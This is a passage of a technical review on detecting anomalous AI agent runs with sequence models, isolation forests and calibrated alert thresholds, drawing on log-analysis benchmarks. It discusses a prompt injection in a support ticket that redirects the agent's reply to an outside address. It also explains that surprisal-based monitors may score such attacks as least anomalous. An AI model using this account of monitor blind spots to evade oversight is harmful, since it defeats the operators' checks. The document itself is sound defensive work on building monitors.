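| Normal training data | 4,855 sessions from the file-system log | About 5,000 sequences per log | 20 to 240 normal windows per data set, including those for validation and testing |
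| Main settings to tune | Window length h, candidates g, network size | Share of keys hidden, candidates g, permitted failures r, weight α | Window length, network size, threshold |
| When a score is available | After each entry | After the sequence or window | After the sequence or window |

The figures for agents are similar. Solomon and colleagues collected over 2,000 benign runs per application, and Advani trained on 5,752. But the number of runs matters less than how often each choice occurs in them. A call with a probability of 0.002 occurs about ten times in 5,000 opportunities. In 500 opportunities it occurs once on average and has a 37% chance of not occurring at all. A model trained on only 500 opportunities can hardly distinguish a rare legitimate call from a forbidden one.

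Training needs no bad runs, but choosing g or r by comparing precision and recall requires some labelled anomalies. Without them, an operator can set a limit from the scores of held-out benign runs, which controls false alarms but doesn't measure recall.

New behaviour makes all three models out of date. Du and colleagues tested DeepLog on a supercomputer's log in which many keys appeared only during certain periods. After training on the first 1% of normal entries, it had a false-positive rate of 40.1%. Training on the first 10% of the log reduced this only to 38.2%. When the researchers updated the model after each false alarm, the rates fell to 1.7% and 1.1%, and recall stayed at 100%. This test assumed that a user correctly identified every false alarm. If a reviewer mistakenly marked an attack as harmless, the update would train the model to treat it as normal.

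Changing the language model behind the agent may not require new sequence rules. *Automata from Agent Traces* found that one automaton accepted the runs of four different language models on the same tasks. But two models can follow the same paths at different frequencies, so the probabilities and the threshold may still need updating.

DeepLog took about one millisecond per log entry on a workstation, so a predictor can easily keep up with an agent. A gateway could score a proposed call before the tool runs and block it if the score is too high. LogBERT and the encoder–decoder normally score a complete run or window, and by then the support agent has usually sent its reply. An operator can apply them to unfinished runs, but has to train them on unfinished benign runs too, or they may flag a normal run for being incomplete.

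### The four test runs

The table assumes that the models have a symbol for unknown tools and score every call in the run.

| Test run | Predictor or masked model, names only | LSTM autoencoder, names only | Models that also read arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOOP | Depends on the history and on how the score combines calls | Uncertain | May also notice repeated arguments |
| NEW TOOL | Yes, as an unknown symbol | Probably | Yes, if the tool's name or arguments are improbable |
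| ORDER | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| RECIPIENT | No | No | Possibly, if the address is improbable given the rest of the run |

A predictor can miss LOOP because each call in the run looks ordinary. Suppose the model uses only the previous call, and the agent follows read_ticket with another search half the time and a draft the other half. Each of these choices has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and every other call has almost none. The maximum is 0.69 for both LOOP and the typical run, and the means are close, at 0.33 for LOOP and 0.23 for the typical run. Only the sum separates them clearly, at 13.2 nats for LOOP and 1.4 for the typical run.

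A longer history helps, because benign runs rarely go back to searching many times. But ten-call windows soon all contain the same alternating searches and reads, so the model can't distinguish the twelfth call from the thirty-eighth. The 20-call rule or a control chart catches LOOP more simply.

Sequence models do best on ORDER, since send_reply almost never follows the first search. DeepLog's top-g rule can still miss it. If read_ticket nearly always follows a search, the other tools all have probabilities near zero, and the model may rank send_reply second more or less by chance. The call would then pass with g = 2, but a threshold on surprisal would catch it.

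To detect RECIPIENT, a model that reads arguments can compare the address with the rest of the run. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) describes a way to measure this for the values that tools return. It computes the average surprisal per token of a text x in two contexts:

S₀(x) = −(1/|x|) ln P(x | tool's description)

S₁(x) = −(1/|x|) ln P(x | whole run so far)

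The difference, S₁ − S₀, shows what the run adds. For example, an outside address in a send_reply call would be well formed under S₀, because send_reply accepts any address, but improbable under S₁ if the ticket had come from somewhere else. If the customer had asked in the ticket for a reply at a work address, S₁ would be lower because that address would already be in the text, and the detector could avoid the false alarm that a fixed rule raises.

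Text planted by an attacker can also make a malicious action easier to predict. If an attacker writes "send the reply to this address" in the ticket, the model reads the address as part of the run and can easily predict that the agent will copy it into send_reply. A detector based on surprisal may therefore give its lowest scores to the attacks in which the agent follows the planted instruction most exactly.

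## How thresholds are chosen and what they promise

A surprisal of 6.2 nats or an isolation-forest score of 0.76 becomes an alert only if the operator has set the threshold at or below that value. The five common ways to set a threshold differ in the data they need and in what they control.

| Method | Data it needs | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Mean plus k standard deviations | A few dozen benign scores | The false-positive rate, but only if the operator knows the shape of the score distribution |
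| Assumed contamination share | Training runs and a guess at how many are bad | The share of training runs above the threshold |
| Quantile of held-out benign scores | Hundreds or thousands of benign runs kept out of training | The average false-positive rate, while new benign runs resemble the held-out ones |
| Extreme-value fit | About 1,000 scores | The approximate false-positive rate, if the tail has the assumed shape |
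| Best F1 | Labelled benign and bad runs | F1 on data with the same share of bad runs |

Only the F1 method uses labelled bad runs. The others can limit false alarms but can't guarantee any recall because, as agentnorm's developer points out, an infinite threshold meets any such limit without flagging any runs.

### Standard deviations and assumed shares

An operator can set the threshold for any anomaly score at the mean plus k standard deviations, the upper limit of a Shewhart chart. *FourStat* (2026), a paper on anomalies in time series, describes this method. Long tails increase false alerts here too. If reconstruction errors follow an exponential distribution, a threshold with k = 3 flags e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, of benign runs. For the support agent, that means about 180 false alerts a day, compared with 13 under a normal distribution.

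Without an assumption about the distribution's shape, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the rate is at most 1/(1 + k²), which is 10% for k = 3. To guarantee 0.5%, the operator would need a k of about 14, and few anomalies would reach that threshold.

For isolation forests, scikit-learn's `contamination="auto"` setting puts the cut-off at 0.5, the score of a run with typical depth, so it doesn't control false alarms. If the operator enters a share instead, the software sets the cut-off to flag that share of the training data, according to the documentation of PiML, a Python toolbox with the same rule. A setting of 5% flags about 5% of the training runs even if all of them are benign. If 1% of the support agent's 10,000 daily runs are bad and the detector flags the top 5%, it raises 500 alerts, of which at most 100 can be true.

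### Ranking a run against held-out benign runs

A quantile of benign scores gives a firmer guarantee. The operator scores n benign calibration runs that were kept out of training. A detector usually gives lower scores to runs it was trained on, so a quantile of training scores would be too low a threshold and cause extra false alarms.

Now suppose a new benign run arrives that is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 runs is equally likely. Its score is then equally likely to take any rank from highest to lowest, so the chance that it is among the ℓ highest is ℓ/(n + 1). For a false-alarm budget α, the operator takes ℓ as the largest whole number that is no more than (n + 1)α, and raises an alert when a new score exceeds the ℓ-th highest calibration score. This gives

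P(false alarm) = ℓ/(n + 1) ≤ α

Ties between scores can only lower this probability.

Statisticians call this a conformal test. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, write it as a p-value. With high scores as the unusual ones, it is

p = (1 + number of calibration runs that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

and the detector flags a run when p ≤ α. The argument doesn't depend on how the detector works, so it applies equally to an LSTM and an isolation forest. It also applies to a detector that hands out random scores, which would keep to the budget and catch almost nothing.

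With n calibration runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). A false-alarm budget of 0.2% therefore requires at least 499 calibration runs, and with exactly 499 the detector flags only runs that score above all of them. If an agentnorm user asks for a 0.2% threshold with only 40 runs, the library uses the highest observed score as the threshold and prints a warning that false alarms will exceed the budget. The formula gives an expected false-alarm rate of 1/41, or 2.4%, about twelve times the budget.

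### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have collected, but the operator has only one. According to Bates and colleagues, the true false-positive rate varies between calibration sets, following a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution. With 499 runs and a 0.2% budget, the average is 0.2%, but there is a 14% chance that the true rate is above 0.4%. With 4,999 runs, that chance falls to about 0.5%. The relative variation depends mainly on the number of calibration runs above the threshold, which is roughly n × α. When that number is about one, as it is with 499 runs, the true rate depends heavily on which runs happened to be collected.

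The error from an unlucky calibration set doesn't average out over a day's traffic. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that p-values from one calibration set are dependent, because every new run is compared with the same scores. If the threshold is too low, it is too low for all 9,900 benign runs, and it stays too low until someone recalibrates.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) found that undetected bad runs in the calibration set often push the false-positive rate well below the budget and reduce the detector's power to find outliers. Suppose 999 calibration runs include ten undetected attacks with the ten highest scores. At a 0.5% budget, the threshold is the fifth-highest score, so a new attack raises an alert only if it scores higher than the fifth-highest of those ten. If bad runs score lower than benign ones,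 as RECIPIENT might, the false-positive rate can exceed the budget, but ten such runs in 999 raise it only from 0.500% to 0.505%.

The larger risk is that new runs stop being exchangeable with old ones. A new model, a new tool or a product recall that brings in unusual tickets can change the scores of benign runs, and the calculation then no longer applies.

### Extrapolating the tail

A budget of one false alarm in 10,000 runs would require 9,999 calibration runs. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, avoid this by fitting a curve to the highest scores and extending it. Their method, peaks over threshold, works as follows:

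1. Collect about 1,000 scores and set an initial threshold t at the 98% quantile, which leaves about 20 scores above it.
2. Subtract t from each of those scores to get the excesses.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses. It has a scale σ and a shape γ, and a larger γ means a heavier tail.
4. Calculate the alert threshold z for the desired probability q:

z = t + (σ/γ) × ((qn/Nₜ)^(−γ) − 1)

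Here n is the number of scores and Nₜ is the number above t. The method relies on a theorem that, for most common distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approach this form, much as averages approach a normal distribution.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs have a maximum surprisal above t = 5 nats, and the fit gives σ = 0.8 and γ = 0.1. For an intended false-alarm rate of q = 1 in 10,000, the threshold z is about 10.6 nats. But with 20 excesses, the standard error of γ is about 0.25, so the true γ could easily be 0.3, which would make the false-alarm rate at 10.6 nats nearly five times the intended one. Raising t leaves even fewer excesses, while lowering it brings in ordinary scores from outside the tail. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) also describes this trade-off.

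Siffer and colleagues tested the method on network traffic, where a burst of connection requests can mean an attacker is scanning for weak points. They calibrated it on 1,000 windows of 50 milliseconds from one day and applied it to the next day's traffic with q = 1 in 10,000. It caught 86% of the malicious traffic flows with a false-positive rate below 4%. The false-positive rate isn't directly comparable with q, because q applies to windows and the researchers counted every flow in a flagged window as flagged. An operator who scores steps but reviews whole runs would face the same mismatch.

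The basic method assumes independent scores from a distribution that doesn't change. A variant for drifting data first subtracts a moving average of recent normal values. On satellite measurements of a magnetic field, the variant's upper limit stayed too high after the pattern changed, because it kept every earlier peak. Siffer and colleagues suggest keeping only the most recent peaks. The method also needs a score with a smooth tail, so it suits surprisal much better than the share of unfamiliar triples, which can take only five values in a six-call run.

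### Why the best F1 gives the wrong threshold

With labelled bad runs, an operator can try every threshold and keep the one with the highest F1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of bad runs flagged, FP the number of benign runs flagged and FN the number of bad runs missed. Many published evaluations of detectors report F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that the best threshold depends on the share of bad examples, b. It flags a score s only if

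b × p(s | bad) / ((1 − b) × p(s | benign)) ≥ TP / (TP + FP + FN)

where the right-hand side uses the counts at the best threshold. The left-hand side is the odds that a run with this score is bad, and those odds fall sharply when bad runs are rare.

Suppose benign scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and bad scores with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The operator chooses the threshold that maximizes F1 on a validation set where half the runs are bad, then deploys the detector on the support agent, where 1% of runs are bad. The table compares that threshold with the best one for the agent's real traffic.

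| | Threshold 0.84, best at 50% bad | Threshold 2.47, best at 1% bad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 32% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 0.7% |
| F1 on the validation set | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| F1 on the agent's traffic | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| False alerts per day | 1,985 | 67 |

The threshold that performs better on the validation set produces about 30 times as many false alerts as the other. A run that scores exactly 0.84 has a 42% chance of being bad in the validation set but less than 1% in real traffic. At five minutes per alert, the operator would need about 170 hours a day to check every run above that threshold.

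Lipton and colleagues also proved that a detector that can't tell the classes apart at all maximises its expected F1 by flagging everything. When half the examples are anomalous, this gives an F1 of 0.67, so a published F1 of 0.7 may represent very little skill.

The operator can correct for the mix by counting each benign validation run 99 times, but this requires knowing the real prevalence. Also, only about three of 500 benign validation runs score above a threshold of 2.47, too few to measure the false-alarm rate well. Even with the right prevalence, the threshold with the best F1 may produce more alerts than the staff can check. agentnorm's developer argues that operators can act on "this fires once per two hundred clean runs" but not on a maximised F1.

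An operator with labelled bad runs can also aim for a fixed recall. Abbasi and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 80% of the attacks in their training data. On new runs from the same benchmark, their gated recurrent unit caught 68% of the attacks.

### How false alarms add up

Five independent detectors that each flag 1% of benign runs together flag 4.9% of them (1 − 0.99⁵). A single detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate per step also flags 4.9% of benign runs with 50 steps (1 − 0.999⁵⁰).

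The combined false-positive rate of several detectors can never exceed the sum of their separate rates, so an operator who divides the false-positive budget equally among them stays within it. In practice, the combined rate is lower than the sum because detectors often flag the same odd runs. In the developer's test of agentnorm, which divides the budget this way among its five detectors, a 1% budget produced a false-positive rate of 0.7% on 2,400 held-out simulated runs.

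Smaller budgets reduce recall. When the developer made one tool result ten times its usual size, agentnorm caught 4.8% of those runs at the 1% budget. Even at a 20% budget it caught only 31%, because the size of ordinary results varies so much. An operator should therefore give more of the budget to detectors that catch anomalies with it, rather than split it evenly by default.

For steps, calibrating on the highest step score in each benign run is usually better than dividing the false-alarm budget by the number of steps. It gives one score per run and accounts for any correlation between steps. A budget of 0.5% per run then requires at least 199 benign runs. Dividing that budget over 50 steps would leave 0.01% per step, which requires at least 9,999 exchangeable step scores. Long runs will still raise a disproportionate number of false alarms.

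At 10,000 runs a day, a 1% budget means about 100 false alerts, which take more than eight hours to check at five minutes each. The operator can also set the budget from the staff time available. Four hours a day is enough for 48 alerts, or a budget of about 0.5%, if none of that time goes to true alerts.

An operator who can wait until the end of the day can instead limit the share of alerts that are false to a tolerated level, d. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the day's m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × d/m, and flags the first k runs. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure keeps the average share of false alerts within d even though the p-values depend on the same calibration runs.

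The procedure needs more calibration runs when bad runs are rarer. Suppose d is 10% and 100 of 10,000 runs score above all n calibration runs. Each of those 100 has a p-value of 1/(n + 1), which must be at most 100 × 0.1/10,000, or 0.001, for the procedure to flag them, so 999 calibration runs are enough. If only ten runs score that high, the operator needs 9,999.

### Separate thresholds for agents and tasks

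A shared threshold has the same problem with mixed tasks as a shared control chart. If a quarter of the support agent's tickets are refunds, a threshold that keeps false alarms to 0.5% overall may flag 2% of benign refunds and no simple questions.

With a separate threshold for each type, the false-positive rate is 0.5% in both groups and overall. The budget doesn't need to be divided, because each run is checked against only one threshold. But each group needs its own calibration runs. At a 0.5% budget, ten task types need at least 1,990 runs in total, and ten times that for reasonably stable thresholds. The task type should also come from something an attacker can't choose, or an attacker could write a ticket that gets the most lenient threshold.

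New agents have no calibration runs of their own. In the test of agentnorm on an unseen agent, the detector for unfamiliar tools flagged every benign run. The library now uses data from the wider population of agents for quantities that are comparable across them, such as the amount of data returned.

### Recalibrating without labels

Soon after a new release, an operator has many unlabelled runs. They can still move the threshold until it flags the same share of runs as before. If the release added 3 nats to every run's score, this would fully repair the detector, because the runs would keep the same order. But no threshold can separate benign runs from bad ones if their scores are now similar.

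Abbasi and colleagues recalibrated detectors for agents whose tools were all absent from the training data, using 200 unlabelled runs to reproduce each detector's earlier alert rate. For a logistic regression on tool counts and general behaviour, the false-positive rate fell from 50–72% to 22–31%, not far above its 19% on familiar tools. The gated recurrent unit's recall fell to 12–27% when they assumed that 2% of runs were attacks. They concluded that recalibration without labels can restore the number of alerts but not how well a detector ranks runs.

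Resetting the threshold to keep the alert rate constant can also hide an attack in progress. If bad runs rise from 1% to 5% of traffic and the operator keeps the alert rate at 1.5%, the detector can catch at most 30% of those bad runs. Before accepting a new threshold, the operator should have someone check a sample of the runs it would no longer flag.

### A 0.5% budget for the support agent

Suppose the operator samples 2,100 runs over several weeks and keeps them out of training. About 21 may be bad. For each detector, a reviewer checks runs from the highest score down, removes the bad ones and stops after finding ten benign ones. This takes at most about 31 checks, or two and a half hours. The reviewer must keep benign runs that look odd, because removing them would lower the threshold and push false alarms over the budget.

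With about 2,079 benign runs left, (n + 1)α is 10.4, so the threshold is the tenth-highest benign score. This threshold gives an expected 48 false alerts a day, but the true figure could plausibly be from 23 to 81. Using the sixth-highest score instead gives about 95% confidence that the false-alert rate is below 0.5%, with an average rate of 0.29%.

Of the four written **rules**, only the 20-call limit has a threshold to adjust. For the other three, the operator can only count how many benign calibration runs break each rule and rewrite any that uses up too much of the budget. A learned list that flags every unfamiliar transition is too strict, because its false-positive rate is 3% by the earlier Good–Turing estimate, six times the budget. Suppose that at least half the triples are unfamiliar in only 0.4% of benign runs. A threshold of 0.5 then meets the budget and still catches ORDER, which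 scores exactly 0.5. It misses NEW TOOL if export_all comes just before the final send_reply, since only two of the run's five triples are then unfamiliar, but the written list of permitted tools still catches that run.

The limit on a **control chart** of calls per run has to be a whole number. If the counts follow the skewed gamma distribution used earlier, a limit of 12 flags 0.7% of benign runs and a limit of 13 flags 0.3%, so the limit should be 13. LOOP, with 40 calls, is far above both. A CUSUM that raises a false alarm every 52 days on average uses almost none of the false alarm budget.

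For the **isolation forest**, the operator should set the threshold at the tenth-highest benign score instead of using the `contamination` setting. LOOP will probably score above that threshold. No useful threshold will catch NEW TOOL, because the forest gives it the same score as a typical run.

For the **sequence model**, the operator sets the threshold at the tenth-highest maximum surprisal. ORDER should score well above it. The legitimate saved reply scores 6.2 nats and occurs in about 20 benign runs a day, so if the threshold falls below 6.2, these runs will use about 40% of the alert budget. Adding the saved reply to a list of known exceptions would free those alerts for other runs, as long as the operator recalibrates afterwards.

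These settings assume that the operator uses only one family. If all four are set at 0.5%, up to 2% of benign runs could raise an alert, or nearly 200 a day. Dividing 0.5% equally among the families leaves 0.125% for each, which makes each threshold the second-highest of that family's 2,079 benign scores. To base each threshold on the tenth-highest score again, the operator would need about 8,000 benign runs. The support agent produces that many in less than a day, but an agent that makes ten runs a day would take more than two years.

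## Experiments on system calls and software logs

Two detectors with the same false-positive rate can differ widely in recall, and only an experiment can show which catches more anomalies. Most of the older experiments used logs from ordinary programs, since AI agents did not yet exist. Sliding windows, DeepLog and LogBERT come from that research. Later researchers found that some of its best results depended on how the tests were set up.

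### System calls in 1999

In *Detecting intrusions using system calls*, Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter (1999) tested whether more complex models would do better than the sliding windows that Forrest and colleagues had introduced three years earlier. They recorded the system calls of eight Unix programs, including a printing program, a login program and a mail server. The mail server produced 71,760 normal traces with 44.5 million calls. They also had data on intrusions into the other programs, such as buffer overflows, Trojan programs and denial-of-service attacks.

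They compared four methods:

- The sliding-window method, stide, uses six-call windows and counts how many of the latest 20 are unfamiliar.
- A variant, t-stide, also counts familiar windows that make up less than 0.001% of the training data.
- RIPPER, a rule-learning program, learns to predict the sixth call in a window from the first five. The detector counts violations of its most reliable rules.
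- A hidden Markov model assumes that a program moves between unobserved states, each with its own probabilities for the next call and the next state. The detector flags a call that only an improbable step could have produced.

At the thresholds the researchers chose, stide, t-stide and the hidden Markov model each caught 96.9% of intrusions on average, and RIPPER caught 95.3%. The difference came from a single trace of the login program.

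The paper plots false-positive rates from one in ten million decisions to one in a thousand. The variant that treated rare windows as suspicious consistently did worst, and none of the other three methods was clearly best. The hidden Markov model had the best average accuracy, but training it on the largest data set took about two months, compared with a few hours for each of the other methods. Warrender and colleagues noted that their way of counting favoured the hidden Markov model, because one misplaced call counts only once for that model but disturbs several windows in the other methods.

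False-positive rates varied more between programs than between methods. The mail server, the most complicated program, was among the hardest to model even though it had the largest training set. The researchers concluded that the choice of data to monitor mattered more than the choice of model. They had few data sets and didn't test whether the differences between methods were statistically significant.

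These rates are per decision, and a trace often had about a thousand calls, so a rate of one in a thousand would roughly amount to flagging every trace.

The poor results of t-stide suggest that sequence models that flag improbable calls may also raise false alarms. Long traces repeat a few sequences so often that other normal sequences look rare by comparison. Similarly, the support agent's saved reply causes false alarms because it is legitimate but uncommon.

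### What happened when the logs stayed in time order

Deep-learning researchers later tested their models on a few public logs. The two they used most are HDFS, the distributed file-system log used to test DeepLog, and BGL, a log from the Blue Gene/L supercomputer. DeepLog's published F1 on HDFS was 0.96, and LogBERT's was 0.82. The two scores come from separate papers, so they can't be used to rank the models.

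Le and Zhang (2022), in *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning*, retested DeepLog and four other models, but not LogBERT. They divided the BGL log into one-hour windows and split these into training and test data in two ways. In the first, they shuffled the windows before splitting them, as some earlier studies had done. In the second, they trained the models on the first 80% of the log and tested them on the rest.

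| Model | Learns from labelled anomalies | F1, shuffled | F1, time order | False-positive rate, shuffled | False-positive rate, time order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLog | No | 0.93 | 0.43 | 1.0% | 56.3% |
| LogAnomaly | No | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.8% | 44.9% |
| PLELog | No, it estimates the labels | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| LogRobust | Yes | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Convolutional network | Yes | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.1% | 3.0% |

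With the data in time order, DeepLog flagged about 456 of the 810 normal hours in the test. Its recall rose from 90% to 99% because it flagged more hours of both kinds, normal and anomalous. When the data was shuffled, the training set had included messages from later in the log. Without them, the test data contained kinds of message that were not in the training set, and DeepLog treated every one as an anomaly. An operator can't train a detector on an agent's future runs, so the time-ordered result is the relevant one for agents.

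*Try with Simpler* (2023), which evaluates a classical statistical method on three public logs and two industrial ones, also used earlier data for training and later data for testing. It reports that this exposes detectors to log events that were absent from the training data, especially in logs that cover long periods.

LogRobust and the convolutional network did much better because they learned from labelled anomalies as well as normal data. They also represented each message by its meaning, so a reworded message could still match one seen in training. Few operators have enough labelled bad runs to train a model this way, and Le and Zhang found that mislabelled training data worsened the performance of such models more than that of models trained only on normal logs.

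The share of anomalies also changed the scores. Le and Zhang removed sequences from HDFS to vary that share. DeepLog's F1 was 0.78 with 1% anomalies and 0.98 with 15%. The increase came from precision, which rose from 64% to 96%, while recall stayed at about 99% and the false-positive rate at 0.6%.

On the shuffled log of another supercomputer, Spirit, DeepLog had an F1 of 0.93 but flagged 61% of normal hours. The published precision and false-positive rate imply that about 80% of the test windows were anomalous, so a detector that flagged every window would have an F1 of 0.89. On a third supercomputer log, Thunderbird, DeepLog flagged all 32 normal hours in the time-ordered test.

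Detection scores also depend on how researchers divide the log. LogAnomaly's F1 on BGL fell from 0.48 with one-hour windows to 0.24 with windows of 20 messages. When Le and Zhang grouped messages by the machine that produced them, DeepLog's F1 rose to 0.998 and its false-positive rate fell to 0.3%. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the grouping, because the grouped test used a random split and 45% of its sequences were anomalous. Still, the result seems encouraging for agents, whose traces already come grouped by run.

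### Whether these logs need a sequence model

Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2023), in *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets*, examined six public data sets and found that most of the anomalies had little to do with the order of events, and that simple detectors were enough to achieve high detection rates. Their accompanying code, *anomaly detection log datasets*, includes results for HDFS. Each detector in the table was trained on about 5,600 normal sessions, roughly 1% of the total, and scored on the rest.

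| What the detector checks | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown event types | 36.0% | 0.02% | 0.53 |
| Unusual length | 37.0% | 0.01% | 0.54 |
| Either of these | 53.7% | 0.03% | 0.69 |
| Number of edits needed to match a known sequence | 57.6% | 0.10% | 0.72 |
| Unfamiliar pairs of events | 80.4% | 0.24% | 0.85 |
| Unfamiliar triples of events | 93.3% | 0.59% | 0.88 |
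| Counts of each event type | 99.0% | 0.25% | 0.96 |

The count detector ignores the order of events, yet its F1 equals DeepLog's published figure. In Le and Zhang's test on HDFS, DeepLog had about the same recall as the count detector and more than twice its false-positive rate, despite training on a much larger share of the log. The comparison is a little unfair to DeepLog, because the count detector used the threshold that gave it the best F1.

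Counts work so well because HDFS sessions contain the same events in different orders. The log's 558,223 normal sessions contain 21,690 distinct sequences but only 257 distinct sets of counts. The three most common sequences differ only in where one event falls among the first four. The count detector ignores order, so harmless reordering can't set it off, but it would also miss the support agent's ORDER run.

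An even simpler detector works on BGL. It learned the event types in 1% of the normal messages, then flagged every message of an unknown type. It caught 99.95% of anomalous messages, with a false-positive rate of 0.11% and an F1 of 0.993. This is the simplest form of learned list, and it scored higher than any of the neural models in Le and Zhang's shuffled test.

The two BGL results use different units, however. A one-hour window contains about 1,300 messages on average, so a false-alarm rate of 0.11% per message would flag about 77% of normal hours if false alarms were independent. The real figure would be lower, because new message types tend to arrive together. The list was also built from messages picked at random from the whole log, which gave it the same advantage that shuffling gave DeepLog. Its high score therefore suggests that the benchmark is easy, but is only weak evidence that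 an operator could rely on such a list.

*ContraLog* (2026) tests a new Transformer-based detector on HDFS, BGL and Thunderbird. In its tests on BGL and Thunderbird, the two supercomputer logs, a window of up to 256 messages counts as anomalous if any one message is abnormal. A detector can therefore score well by recognising individual messages, without using their order. A high score on these windows is weak evidence that a model could detect actions in the wrong order, such as an agent replying to a ticket before reading it.

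DeepLog's false alarms came from valid behaviour that was missing from the training data. *AnomalyGen* (2026) argues that this problem affects classical, supervised and unsupervised detectors, and uses a program's source code to generate more training examples. That makes sense for ordinary software, where the code determines which paths are possible. The support agent's next call depends on a language model, so the surrounding code would show which tools exist but not the order in which the model will call them.

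### Login records in 2026

Henshaw and Karmakar (2026), in *From Noise to Signal*, compared rules and a tree-based detector with language models. They built a small test network with a monitored Linux computer and an attacking machine. They condensed the login records into 75 scenarios and labelled 24 normal and 51 anomalous. Twenty of the anomalous scenarios were borderline cases, such as several failed logins followed by a successful one from the same address.

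Wazuh, a security monitoring system, applied its predefined rules for remote logins and user authentication. OpenSearch, a search and analytics platform, ran Random Cut Forest on numerical features derived from the login records. Random Cut Forest is a relative of the isolation forest designed for continuous data. The three language models judged written descriptions of the scenarios.

| Detector | Anomalous scenarios flagged, of 51 | Borderline ones flagged, of 20 | Normal scenarios flagged, of 24 |
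|---|---|---|---|
| Wazuh (rules) | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| OpenSearch (Random Cut Forest) | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 16 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35 | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 16 | 5 | 0 |

Llama caught nearly three times as many anomalies as Wazuh with only one more false positive. But its input was easier, because the descriptions had already gathered scattered log entries into a sentence or so, which is a large part of detecting a pattern. The prompt also gave the models seven warning signs to look for, such as perfectly timed retries and changing network addresses, along with the severity scale the researchers used to label the scenarios. Henshaw and Karmakar acknowledge that the experiment doesn't prove that the models' ability to process meaning caused the improvement. They didn't test the models without the warning signs or on raw logs.

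Wazuh's result also depends on which rules it had. An operator could write a rule for failed logins followed by a success from one address. The study therefore measures how well a set of predefined rules covered these scenarios, not how well rules can work in general.

With only 24 normal scenarios, the false-positive rates are too imprecise to rank the detectors. OpenSearch had no false positives, but its true rate could still be as high as 14%. If Llama's observed rate of 8.3% held for the support agent, Llama would raise about 825 false alerts a day, and at 1% prevalence its precision would be about 10%. Qwen's F1 of 0.805 is slightly below the 0.81 that a detector would get by flagging every scenario.

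GPT-OSS failed mostly because of its output format. Only 22 of its 75 answers followed the required structure, but 21 of those were correct. Two repeat runs each gave 29 usable answers. An operator who puts a language model in an alert pipeline needs a fallback for answers that the software can't read. Speed is less of a problem for the support agent. At Llama's average of 1.86 seconds per scenario, checking 10,000 runs one after another would take about five hours.

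### Why agents are harder to model

Software logs are unusually regular. In HDFS, a single set of event counts describes 54% of normal sessions, and the two most common sets describe 71%. The program does a fixed amount of work even when the order changes, whereas an agent can vary both the order and the amount. On the same ticket, the support agent may need one search or three, and both runs may be fine. A count detector that rarely raises false alarms on HDFS would probably raise more on the agent's runs.

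In the 1999 experiments, simple programs were easier to model than the mail server, and Warrender and colleagues linked the difference to the server's complexity and varied use. A support agent is more like the mail server, since its behaviour depends on what strangers write to it. But in *Automata from Agent Traces*, a single automaton fitted four language models, which suggests that agent behaviour may still have some of the structure that sliding windows rely on.

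The anomalies also differ. Many failed HDFS sessions stop after two events, whereas a typical normal session has about 20, so a length check alone catches over a third of all anomalies. LOOP is similarly obvious. RECIPIENT is visible only in the arguments, which most of the detectors tested on these logs discard before analysis.

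## Experiments on the runs of AI agents

Most detectors that researchers have tested on agents' runs read text as well as event names, so their input at least includes the data that could reveal RECIPIENT. The experiments cover isolation forests, autoencoders, LogBERT and classifiers trained on labelled attacks. Several also include a language model that reads each run and labels it normal or anomalous, as a standard for judging the detectors that need less compute.

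### An isolation forest and a recurrent autoencoder

Advani trained a detector called Trajectory Guard on 5,752 benign runs from two public collections. One collection has steps written as plain commands, such as "Check roaming charges", and the other has structured tool calls. To create anomalies, Advani took benign runs held out from training and had GPT-5 insert one to three steps that didn't belong. For example, GPT-5 added a step to close the music app between the steps to look up new music releases and a rock chart. The main test set had 1,000 benign runs and 836 altered ones.

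Trajectory Guard checks both whether a run is coherent and whether it suits its task. One part of the network turns the task description into a vector of 128 numbers. Another part, a gated recurrent unit, reads the embeddings of the steps in order and compresses them into a vector of the same size, from which a second unit rebuilds the steps. Training minimises

L = L_match + 0.5 × L_rebuild

L_rebuild is the mean squared reconstruction error. L_match compares a task with its own run and with a run from another task:

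L_match = max(0, d(task, own run) − d(task, other run) + 1)

Here d is the distance between two vectors. If a task is 0.4 from its own run and 1.1 from the other run, the loss is 0.3. The loss reaches zero once the other run is at least 1 farther away than the task's own run. Training with either loss requires no bad runs, because other benign runs serve as mismatches. Advani did use bad runs to set the threshold, choosing the value with the best F1 on a validation set that included runs altered by GPT-5.

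Advani compared Trajectory Guard with four language models that judged the runs and with three detectors that learn from benign runs, namely an isolation forest, a one-class support vector machine (SVM) and a variational autoencoder. The SVM draws a boundary around the benign data and flags whatever falls outside it. The variational autoencoder compresses each input into a probability distribution instead of a single vector. The false-positive rates in the table are estimates from the published precision and recall.

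| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash as judge | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 6% | 603 ms |
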